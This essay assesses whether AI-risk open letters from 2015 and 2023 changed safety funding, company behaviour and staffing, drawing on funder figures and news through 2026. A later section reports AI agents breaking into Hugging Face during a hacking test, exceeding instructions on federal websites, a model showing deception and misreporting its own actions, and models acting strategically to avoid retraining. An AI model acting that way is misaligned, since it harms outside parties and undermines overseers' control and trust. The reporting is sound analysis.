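- ensuring that a system behaves properly after deployment
- self-inspection and self-repair
- changing a system's behaviour when it is not what people expected

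Parts of the NSF's call resemble FLI's texts. Its stated purpose is for intelligent systems to "behave as intended", and the 2015 letter had asked for systems that do what people want. The third topic is close to a question in FLI's call about keeping control of a system once it is running. Munoz-Avila is one of two officials whom researchers could contact, which fits the story. But the NSF does not mention FLI, the open letter, Russell, superintelligence or catastrophe. It attributes the call to growing interest among researchers in the field. That may also be true, since Tom Dietterich, president of the main professional association for AI researchers, had just won an FLI grant to study how systems can diagnose their own failures.

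The NSF also added no money. It described the call as "neither a special competition nor a new program", and proposals had to compete with all the others for the existing budget. At most, the letter could have shifted some of that budget towards topics FLI cared about. Whether it did depends on which proposals the NSF went on to fund.

The evidence is also second-hand. Neither Munoz-Avila nor the NSF has confirmed it in the documents. The staff whose views the review reports include Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the letter's attachment and helped FLI run its grants. He was not an independent source, but his involvement put him in a good position to know what had happened. The claim is modest and specific enough to be believable, and Open Philanthropy added that it did not know whether the contact was related to FLI's grants.

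Open Philanthropy's other suggestion about a government agency is much weaker. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme on "explainable" AI, meaning systems that can give people understandable reasons for their decisions. Open Philanthropy thought this "may be related" to the interest and press coverage around FLI's grants, but said it had no specific information about a connection. Armed forces have their own reasons to want to know why a machine recommends something, so the fact that the programme followed the letter adds almost nothing to the case that the letter had an effect.

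### How much of the field's growth the grants explain

The researcher Sebastian Farquhar estimated spending on AI safety for 2014 to 2016 in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He also tried to count money in the year when people did the work, which for a grant can be long after the announcement. His estimates, in millions of dollars, divide roughly like this:

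| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 0.80 | 0.93 | 2.85 |
| Non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 2.09 |
| Industry | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

(The 2016 column falls slightly short of its total because of rounding.)

Spending nearly doubled in 2015, the year of the letter, but FLI's grants accounted for very little of the increase. More than nine tenths of it came from MIRI, whose budget grew by $0.7 million, and from companies, which spent money for the first time, also $0.7 million. The only FLI money in Farquhar's figures for that year is $0.13 million for the new centre at Oxford and Cambridge.

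In 2016 spending rose by another $3.28 million. Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016. For the full $6.7 million in grants, that would be $2.5 million, or about three quarters of the rise. His own figures put the FLI grants' contribution at about $2.2 million, or two thirds of the rise, because he left out three grants on subjects such as autonomous weapons and the future of work, and estimated the Oxford and Cambridge centre separately. Industry added $0.9 million, most of the rest. Without any FLI money, spending would have grown by a little over a third in 2016 instead of doubling.

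The result depends heavily on the assumption about timing. FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it (about $2.6 million) on research grants. Counting the money when FLI paid it would put most of the effect in 2015 and much less in 2016. Farquhar's choice is reasonable, because universities often hold money for months before spending it. But three annual figures are too few to distinguish a break in the trend from growth that was already fast.

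Two thirds is also too high an estimate of how much of the new research the grants produced, because some of the projects would have happened anyway. If, for illustration, a third of the FLI money went to such projects, the grants' share of the rise would fall to 44%.

The relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy could also distort Farquhar's estimate. He excluded people who worked on topics such as verification or transparency for reasons unrelated to existential risk. A computer scientist who had studied verification for years would therefore enter his figures after winning an FLI grant, even if the work did not change. His estimate of AI safety spending would then rise without any more research being done.

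Farquhar's industry figures probably exaggerate how much companies contributed to the growth in safety research. He assumed that each safety researcher cost a company about $300,000 a year, but several had moved from non-profits or universities, which raises spending much more than it raises the amount of research. If so, the FLI grants account for slightly more of the growth in research than his totals suggest.

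These calculations all concern the grants. The letter's share of the credit depends on what Musk would have done without it, and he seems to have been ready to spend money on AI risk anyway. Farquhar dated the field's rapid growth from the 2014 publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and did not mention the letter.

The money was also temporary. Farquhar warned that the grants to FLI's teams and to FHI would end in 2018, "potentially creating a funding cliff", though FLI had just announced a second round. Musk was no longer the obvious person to fill the gap. Karnofsky observed that by May 2016 Musk was giving his time and much of his money to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy then knew of no other private funder of similar size focused on the risks of advanced AI.

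## Safety funding after the 2023 statements

By 2022 Open Philanthropy was no longer the only large private funder of AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the fund closed. Some recipients had to give money back. The field had therefore just lost one of its main donors when the 2023 statements appeared and its subject became widely known.

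### What the figures count

McAleese used funders' grant databases to track funding for research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and updated the figures in January 2025. They exclude work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. By this count, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, out of about $111 million from all tracked sources that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs mainly on Tallinn's money, was the second-largest funder in 2023, giving about $30 million.

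Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has since published its own figures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives figures for technical safety research only, while those in its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* also include security and field-building (training people and setting up organisations). All amounts in this table are for this funder alone.

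| Year | McAleese's count | Technical safety research | Technical safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | no figure | no figure |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | no figure | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | no figure | no figure | over $1 billion (expected) |

These columns use different definitions, so they can't safely be combined. The first column shows the funder's giving rising 38% from 2023 to 2024, the year after the statements. Comparing $46 million for 2023 in the first column with $168 million for 2024 in the last would make giving appear to have nearly quadrupled. The rest of that apparent increase comes from the change of definition, but its timing means it could be mistaken for an effect of the statements. Neither of the funder's own series starts before 2024, so neither can show whether the trend changed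 in 2023.

Even the 38% rise is hard to interpret. It amounts to $17.6 million, and McAleese counts the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. In 2021, a five-year grant to Russell's research centre at Berkeley came to $11 million. Two grants of that size in one year would be enough to produce the whole rise.

The 2026 figure has the same problem, because Coefficient Giving counts commitments. Its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field. The two grants total more than $138 million, but come to about $58 million a year. Coefficient Giving has also encouraged its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing power, so research will probably grow more slowly than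 funding.

Some money can also be counted twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the 2022 budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, so adding the two funders' grants together would double-count that share. McAleese removes this overlap. Totals can also be too low, because Open Philanthropy's public database generally leaves out money from donors who give on its advice. Berger (2025) reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that these donors supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed for all causes in 2024. According to Stanford PACS, they gave over $200 million of the total of just over $1 billion in 2025. As their share grows, a series built from the database will increasingly understate the total.

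Safety spending by universities and companies is even harder to count. In 2022 the British research funder UKRI announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of several priorities. Whether any of that counts as safety funding depends on the definition, which is also why McAleese's estimates of universities' annual contribution range from $220,000 to $64 million. For OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, the estimate is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese multiplied guesses about the size of each safety team by typical salaries, then doubled the result to cover other costs. This gives a rough idea of the scale of spending at one moment, but doesn't show whether it changed after the statements.

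### When the rise came

Donors responded quickly in 2015. Musk made his pledge four days after FLI announced the letter, and Open Philanthropy made its own grant about six months after the Puerto Rico conference. If the 2023 statements had moved donors in the same way, funding should have started to rise by the end of that year, and the increase should have been clear in 2024.

The chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) that its grants for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, hadn't "increased much yet" in 2023. A year later Berger judged that its spending on technical safety in 2024 had been "too slow". Its technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025 and continued to rise sharply in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, committed $352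 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

The flat funding figures for 2023 don't prove that the statements left donors unmoved, because a shortage of grantmaking staff could plausibly have delayed any effect by a year or more. Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them only doubled. Berger said that, as a result, the foundation could not take up all the opportunities that AI's new prominence had created. It began a large hiring round in autumn 2023, but a search for a senior outsider to run technical safety failed, and the programme got its new head only in late 2024.

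But the delay does not explain the later acceleration well. If donors had received one push in 2023 and a shortage of staff had held back the result, growth should have slowed once hiring caught up. Instead, the broader total doubled in 2025 and is on course to nearly triple in 2026. The explanation also fits poorly with Berger's observation that policymakers had less appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, just before the money arrived. As late as March 2026, the chief executive warned in a letter that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. The decisions that took it past $1 billion came later, about three years after the statements.

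Coefficient Giving's spending on other causes is a rough control, because warnings about AI are unlikely to raise spending on malaria. In December 2025, the funder committed $175 million for 2026 to the charities that GiveWell recommends, most of them in global health. It later raised this to $1 billion, citing expected growth in future funding, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, about the same proportional rise as its AI grants. Biosecurity is an imperfect control because one fear about AI is that it will help people design pathogens. Global health has no such connection, so its increase suggests that a good part of the growth in 2026 comes from the funder having more money to give.

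Most of that money belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half during 2022, largely because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, dropped. By March 2024 they had regained half of the loss. The statements therefore came out when the main funder was poorer than at the end of 2021. By March 2026, Good Ventures was eager to give faster.

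Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors who have become rich from AI. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the new donors gave away a tenth of that each year, they would spend roughly $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. It is unclear how much of the money will go to safety, and Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what to expect.

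The available figures from other funders fit the same pattern. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. Tallinn's fund gave about $35 million in 2025, not much more than in 2023. He had worried about AI since before the 2015 letter and didn't need a public statement to persuade him.

### The reasons funders gave

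Open Philanthropy began to reconsider its priorities at the end of 2022, and early in 2023 it lifted a pause on new commitments for catastrophic risks. The review started before either statement, so neither can have prompted it, though both could have affected its conclusion. Open Philanthropy decided to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it found good enough grants. Berger attributed the plan to the fall in assets, the collapse of FTX and the new prominence of AI.

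The fall in assets indirectly favoured catastrophic risks by raising the standard that grants had to meet. Global health grants tend to be about equally cost-effective, so a slightly higher standard rules out many of them. Grants for catastrophic risks vary much more, and the best remained far above any likely standard.

Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. When FTX collapsed, expected future funding for work on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Where Open Philanthropy lacks better data, it assumes that returns are logarithmic, which means that halving a field's funding doubles the value of the next dollar. On that assumption, grants in the field had become more than twice as cost-effective by the end of 2022, before the 2023 statements were published.

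The statements could have affected funding by making AI more prominent. Berger thought this prominence had mixed implications. Catastrophic risk from AI now received plenty of attention, which made the cause less neglected, but few other philanthropists had followed with money. The range of policies people considered possible had also widened a great deal, which made progress look more achievable. Berger called this range the "Overton window", a term CAIS's supporters had also used to explain the purpose of the extinction statement. That a funder counted a wider window as a reason to spend more is fairly good evidence that the statements had an indirect effect.

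The link is not documented, however. Berger pointed to legislation, international meetings and new government safety institutes for the wider window, and to models such as ChatGPT for the public interest in AI. The same review lists the extinction statement among the achievements of Open Philanthropy's grantees, not among the reasons for changing the budget. Berger also estimated that the supply of grants worth making had been growing by around 50% a year, and saw early signs that this growth was slowing. If the statements had brought many new researchers and projects into the field within a few months, growth should have sped up.

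The closest any funder has come to naming the extinction statement as a reason is a 2025 essay by Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. (Emily Oehlsen is the organisation's president.) They listed four ways in which the field had changed since 2015:

- AI had advanced quickly.
- People agreed more about the worst risks.
- Experiments had begun to produce evidence of those risks, such as models that behaved strategically to avoid retraining.
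- Governments had come to treat AI as a matter of economic and military competition.

Under the second, Berger and Oehlsen noted that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI should be a global priority like avoiding nuclear war. This is the content of the extinction statement, though they did not name it. The passage shows that the signatures were still useful two years later as proof that the worry was respectable. It is much weaker evidence of why the organisation gave more, because the next part of the essay's series asks other donors for money, and a writer making that case would naturally quote the heads of AI companies. Open Philanthropy had also been funding AI safety since 2015 and did not need Altman's signature to take the risk seriously.

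The funder explained its spending increases by pointing to changes in the technology. Berger gave two reasons for the low spending in 2024: difficulty hiring, and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Berger thought the disappointment had lasted too long, because more capable models were making the research more productive. Researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems. In early 2025 the organisation invited proposals and planned to spend at least $40 million. By the end of the year it had made more than 200 technical safety grants, totalling $157 million.

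Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for the much larger increase in 2026. The first was that many experts had come to expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI grantmaking also expected it sooner after seeing the rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and what the tools could do in daily use. The second reason was the expected wave of donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

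Neither statement appears in these explanations, which is only moderate evidence against a direct effect. Funders write such posts for grantees and other donors, who want to know about current plans rather than what influenced the funders in 2023. The posts would also show little sign of any effect on individual donors or new staff.

### Three programmes from 2023

The pause letter called for public funding for technical safety research, and the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme appears to be a response. The programme offered $10 million in each of 2023 and 2024 for research on how AI systems handle unfamiliar conditions, how to monitor them, and how to inspect the internal logic of trained models for behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. It had dedicated funding, whereas the NSF's 2015 call had only referred researchers to the existing budget.

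But the NSF published the call in February 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 and about a month before the pause letter, so neither statement could have prompted the programme. A leaked draft of the letter could not have prompted it either, because the letter was a response to GPT-4. Open Philanthropy, an existing funder of AI safety, did contribute directly, providing $5 million of the $20 million, as McAleese notes. Simply adding government and philanthropic grants together would count that $5 million twice.

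On 25 October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million fund for safety research. Most of the money was for better evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Leaders from all four companies had signed the extinction statement in May, which may have made it awkward to spend nothing on the problem. But the companies had another reason to announce something that week, because the British government was about to host them at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The fund also doesn't match a distinctive request from either 2023 statement, since the extinction statement didn't ask companies for research money and the pause letter asked for public money.

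OpenAI announced its own $10 million grant programme on 14 December 2023, for academics, students, non-profits and independent researchers. It funded technical research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, how to interpret what goes on inside a model, and how people can oversee systems whose work is too complex for them to check. This programme also came after both statements, and OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist had signed the one in May. The simplest explanation is that people who already worried about losing control of AI were likely both to sign a statement and to fund research. If so, that concern led to both the signatures and the grants, and the signatures did not cause the grants.

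Both sums were small for the companies concerned. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, a thousand times the size of either fund. The sums were more substantial for researchers outside the companies, totalling $20 million against the $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave that year by McAleese's count. These two programmes are better candidates for an effect of the extinction statement on money than the billion dollars of 2026, because the companies' leaders had put their names to the concern only a few months before. However, there is no record of the companies connecting the programmes to the statement.

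### Where FLI and CAIS got their money

FLI was rich well before the pause letter. Its known institutional funding had been modest, with $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from Tallinn's fund, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future of Life Institute*. But in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens of a joke currency called Shiba Inu, nominally worth $665 million. The currency's promoters had sent them to him during a speculative boom. Buterin expected that FLI could sell only a small part of them, but it raised about $500 million, by his account in MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026).

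The gift was fifty times what Musk had pledged in 2015, so FLI did not depend on the pause letter to attract donors. It also allowed FLI to become a funder, and FLI now supports doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers through a fellowship in Buterin's name. McAleese reasonably leaves the gift out of the funding series. Its nominal value is about six times the 2024 total for all tracked sources, so including it in 2021 would make funding appear to have collapsed afterwards.

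CAIS depended on Open Philanthropy. Four awards appear in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant |

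The first three grants total $10.6 million, and all three predate the extinction statement, which CAIS published on 30 May. CAIS's total revenue in 2022 was $6.66 million, according to Cause IQ, which compiles the tax filings of American non-profits. If CAIS booked the November grant in that year, one funder provided more than three quarters of its income.

The clearest connection between funding and the extinction statement is that earlier funding contributed to the statement. Open Philanthropy paid much of the cost of the organisation that wrote to the signatories, checked their names and handled the press, and Berger later claimed some credit for the result. There is no sign in the grant records that Open Philanthropy gave the money for this purpose. It mentioned only research and field-building in its description of the November 2022 grant, but added advocacy in its description of the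 April grant.

Support for CAIS shrank after the statement. The October award was less than half the April one, and Good Ventures described it as an exit grant to cover about a year of operations. It gave no reason for leaving, but disapproval of the statement is unlikely, because Berger still listed the statement among the achievements of Open Philanthropy's grantees the following March. Although the statement made headlines worldwide, CAIS lost the continued backing of its main funder and would have to find most of its money elsewhere from late 2024.

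## Whether companies paused and whether safety staff grew

The pause letter's central request required only that a few laboratories agree to it. None of the leading ones did, and their leaders gave reasons that are worth checking against what the companies did later.

### The replies in 2023

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded in a podcast interview two days after the letter came out, according to *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023). Asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai said other companies would carry on. He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". He favoured regulation and thought the people behind the letter meant it as a conversation starter. Microsoft declined to comment.

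Google was training a new model, Gemini, for part of the six months in which the letter had asked companies to pause. It announced the work in May 2023, and in December it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests.

Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all declined to sign the call for a pause. Hassabis has since said that only the signatories would have stopped, that a pause needed the whole world, including China, and that nobody could monitor it. He also thought a pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium and by the end a teenager in a garage might have the computing power of a data centre. In 2023, by contrast, there were only a few leading developers, and they knew each other.

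The argument about chips suits the ten-year moratorium that Hassabis imagined, but chips would not have improved enough in six months to give individuals the computing power of a data centre. His point about the rest of the world is stronger. The letter partly addressed it by proposing a government-imposed moratorium as a fallback. Pichai's reply was therefore an objection to the voluntary pause and close to an argument for the moratorium, though he did not ask for one.

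In February 2023, OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models. The letter quoted this and said that the point had come. Altman responded at an MIT event in mid-April, saying that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5: "We are not and won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

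Altman offered his statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 as a correction to the letter, not as a concession. He gave no end date and no way to check the claim, which covered only one future model. He also said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out. The Decoder (2023) noted that his denial was at odds with a Morgan Stanley analysis from February. Even if Altman was right, OpenAI had made its plans for GPT-5 before it read the letter, so it did not pause training in response.

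### Musk and xAI

Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, was setting up his own AI laboratory. Nevada's business register, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), records the formation of X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023, nearly three weeks before the letter became public. GPT-4, which prompted the letter, had not yet been released, so Musk formed the company before the letter existed. He had also bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, according to an Insider report cited in ABS-CBN's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*.

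At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer for the company raised this and asked why Musk had not disclosed his plans. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed. The live coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but according to the Nevada filing, he incorporated the company first.

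The requested six-month pause would have hindered xAI very little, because in March 2023 it had no model near the level of GPT-4 and the pause would have given it time to catch up. This doesn't establish Elon Musk's motive for signing, but it makes his signature poor evidence of restraint, since he went on to build the kind of system he had asked others to delay.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

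A year after the letter, Aguirre complained that even companies that took safety seriously were experimenting until their systems became "manifestly dangerous, and only then considering a pause". That description fits what OpenAI did two years later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Apparent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model could be unusually good at hacking |
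| Late September | Training of its latest models, until it had more safeguards | Its agents' unexpected behaviour on US government websites |
| 28 September (confirmed) | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own alignment tests |

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing well at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, while staff tightened security and extended their monitoring. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, and *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August.

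OpenAI gave two reasons: the attack, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not mention any open letter.

Outside pressure may have played a part. TechSpot noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down just over a week before OpenAI's announcement on 18 August. But OpenAI had first halted work in July, so the threat could have prompted the announcement but not the original decision to halt work.

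The second halt came in late September, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites over the summer. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. In a statement quoted by Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to pause again.

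Two or three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its permissions and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

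The result must have been unwelcome, because on 1 September OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the original Astra never went after off-limits targets, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 56% of the time. An update then made Astra less trustworthy, which OpenAI found in its own tests before the release.

These decisions fell far short of the joint, verifiable six-month pause the letter had requested. OpenAI acted alone, based on its own test results, and its first halt lasted two weeks and covered only part of its training. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after training it, and confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that no private company should make it. The pause letter contained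 the same objection to unelected technology leaders making such decisions.

OpenAI's actions can also be explained without the letter. An attack on another company and a model that misreports its own actions are reason enough for a developer to hold back, particularly one preparing to sell shares to the public. An indirect influence is harder to rule out. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, after both of that year's statements, and without such a framework there might have been no threshold to cross. But no record connects the framework with either statement.

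In 2023 Pichai doubted that a company could usefully stop while its competitors carried on. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its work, although Anthropic, its closest rival, had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI admitted that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A short pause by one company was evidently possible, but this one lasted only two weeks, so it is a weak test of Pichai's claim.

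By late September the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown. OpenAI has since moved closer to what the letter asked for. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In another policy statement, OpenAI promises to argue for international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Three years of more capable models and a summer of incidents seem more likely to have caused the change than renewed attention to the letter.

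### Counting the people

A statement that did not stop any laboratory might still have persuaded people to work on safety. McAleese, whose estimates of safety funding start in the same period, has also estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) the field employs. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work split among part-time staff.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
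|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 300 | about 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | about 100 | about 500 | 71% |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese compiled the 2025 figures by searching for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visiting their websites. He estimated the number of staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, and described the final number as an intuitive guess. Readers of his posts supplied many corrections.

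The main objection to McAleese's count was that it covered people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety, so it left out academics who study the subject without using the label. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with McAleese's 10, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. The count was also too high in places. McAleese listed 25 full-time-equivalent staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

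He also treated companies unevenly. The policy list includes teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. For technical staff, he gave a figure of 30 at Google DeepMind, but one reader put its safety team at more than 40.

Such problems are normal for a field with no agreed definition. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours also estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, but with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500, which includes every figure in the table.

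### A forecast made before the statements

In 2022, before either of the 2023 statements, McAleese fitted a growth curve to the number of technical researchers. The curve can serve as a rough counterfactual, so comparing later counts with it is a better test than looking at the raw totals. It predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he counted 620. By this measure, the statements and everything else that happened after 2022 could have added at most 136 FTEs.

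Much of the excess disappears on inspection:

1. McAleese had entered one organisation, Apart Research, twice. After corrections his count fell to 604, and the excess to 120.
2. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, accounts for 50. Without it the excess is 70.
3. Seven entries stand at the end of his table, out of date order, and look like late additions. All seven are for researchers or groups that he dates to 2022 or earlier, such as Stanford's Center for AI Safety with 20 FTEs. Together they come to 55. If the 2022 list left them out, the excess is 15.

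The third step is partly a guess, but the 2022 list had only 20 technical organisations, and the 2025 list has 39 that already existed by the end of 2022. McAleese had clearly added organisations that he left out the first time. One reader noticed that his new figures for 2016 were more than double his old ones. McAleese put this down to the extra organisations and a change of method.

The calculation also has a weakness in the other direction. The forecast already allowed for some new organisations, so subtracting the whole UK institute probably takes out too much. Some of the 55 people may also have joined their groups after 2022. The excess seems to lie between zero and 120, but the count could easily be wrong by more than 120.

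The excess disappears if growth is measured from McAleese's headline 2022 figure of 300 technical researchers. He estimated that year that the number had been growing by 28% a year, and three more years at that rate would give 629, slightly more than he later counted. The curve gave a lower forecast because it covered only the organisations on his list, which had a little over 200 researchers. The 300 also included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees, a category the 2025 count doesn't have. On either comparison, the technical field was growing fast before 2023 and kept growing at a broadly similar rate.

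### When organisations started

McAleese noticed that technical work began to grow quickly around 2020, while policy and advocacy work sped up around 2023. His tables give a founding year for each organisation, and sorting them by year confirms the difference (leaving out the duplicate):

| Founded | Technical | Policy, governance and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
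| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |

The number of new technical groups jumped in 2021 and 2022 and fell slightly in 2023. If the statements had set off a rush to start research groups, the number should have risen clearly in 2023 or 2024, but 15 groups started in 2024, only one more than the 14 in 2022. The list also overrepresents recent years, because groups that have since closed are less likely to be on it.

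In policy and advocacy, by contrast, 20 of the 45 organisations date from 2023 or later, and they employ 195 of the 489 people on the list. Government bodies account for 85 of those 195, with 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK institute (not counting its technical staff) and 10 at the American institute. Whether the risk statements contributed to this growth depends on why governments created these bodies, and the British one grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced before the pause letter.

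PauseAI, an advocacy group founded in 2023, is the new organisation that most closely matches a statement. Its name matches the letter's distinctive demand for a pause. Yudkowsky's TIME article asked for a shutdown, so the letter is more likely to have been the model. This is evidence that the letter had an effect, but a small one, since McAleese puts PauseAI at 20 full-time equivalents, about 4% of the policy and advocacy staff.

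McAleese's historical series also reflects little more than the years in which organisations were founded. He assumed that each organisation had the same number of staff in every year since its founding. The series therefore lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards, although the company was new then and had nothing like that many. If an existing laboratory had doubled its safety team in June 2023, the series would not show it.

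### Safety teams inside the companies

The first company safety teams were tiny. Farquhar's estimates of industry spending imply about two safety researchers in 2015 and about five in 2016, assuming $300,000 per researcher. In 2022 McAleese estimated that DeepMind and OpenAI had 10 each. His 2025 estimates are 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 40 for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

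OpenAI's safety staff grew and then shrank, which its modest total doesn't show. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team had about 20 members, according to Leike, compared with perhaps five to ten in its predecessor.

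The extinction statement may not have led to the team, even though the team looks like the clearest example of an effect on staffing because OpenAI announced it five weeks after Altman and Sutskever signed. The team grew out of an existing group and, as with OpenAI's grants, its leaders' long-standing worry is enough to explain both the team and Sutskever's signature. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after launching it, so any obligation Altman's signature created was a weak one.

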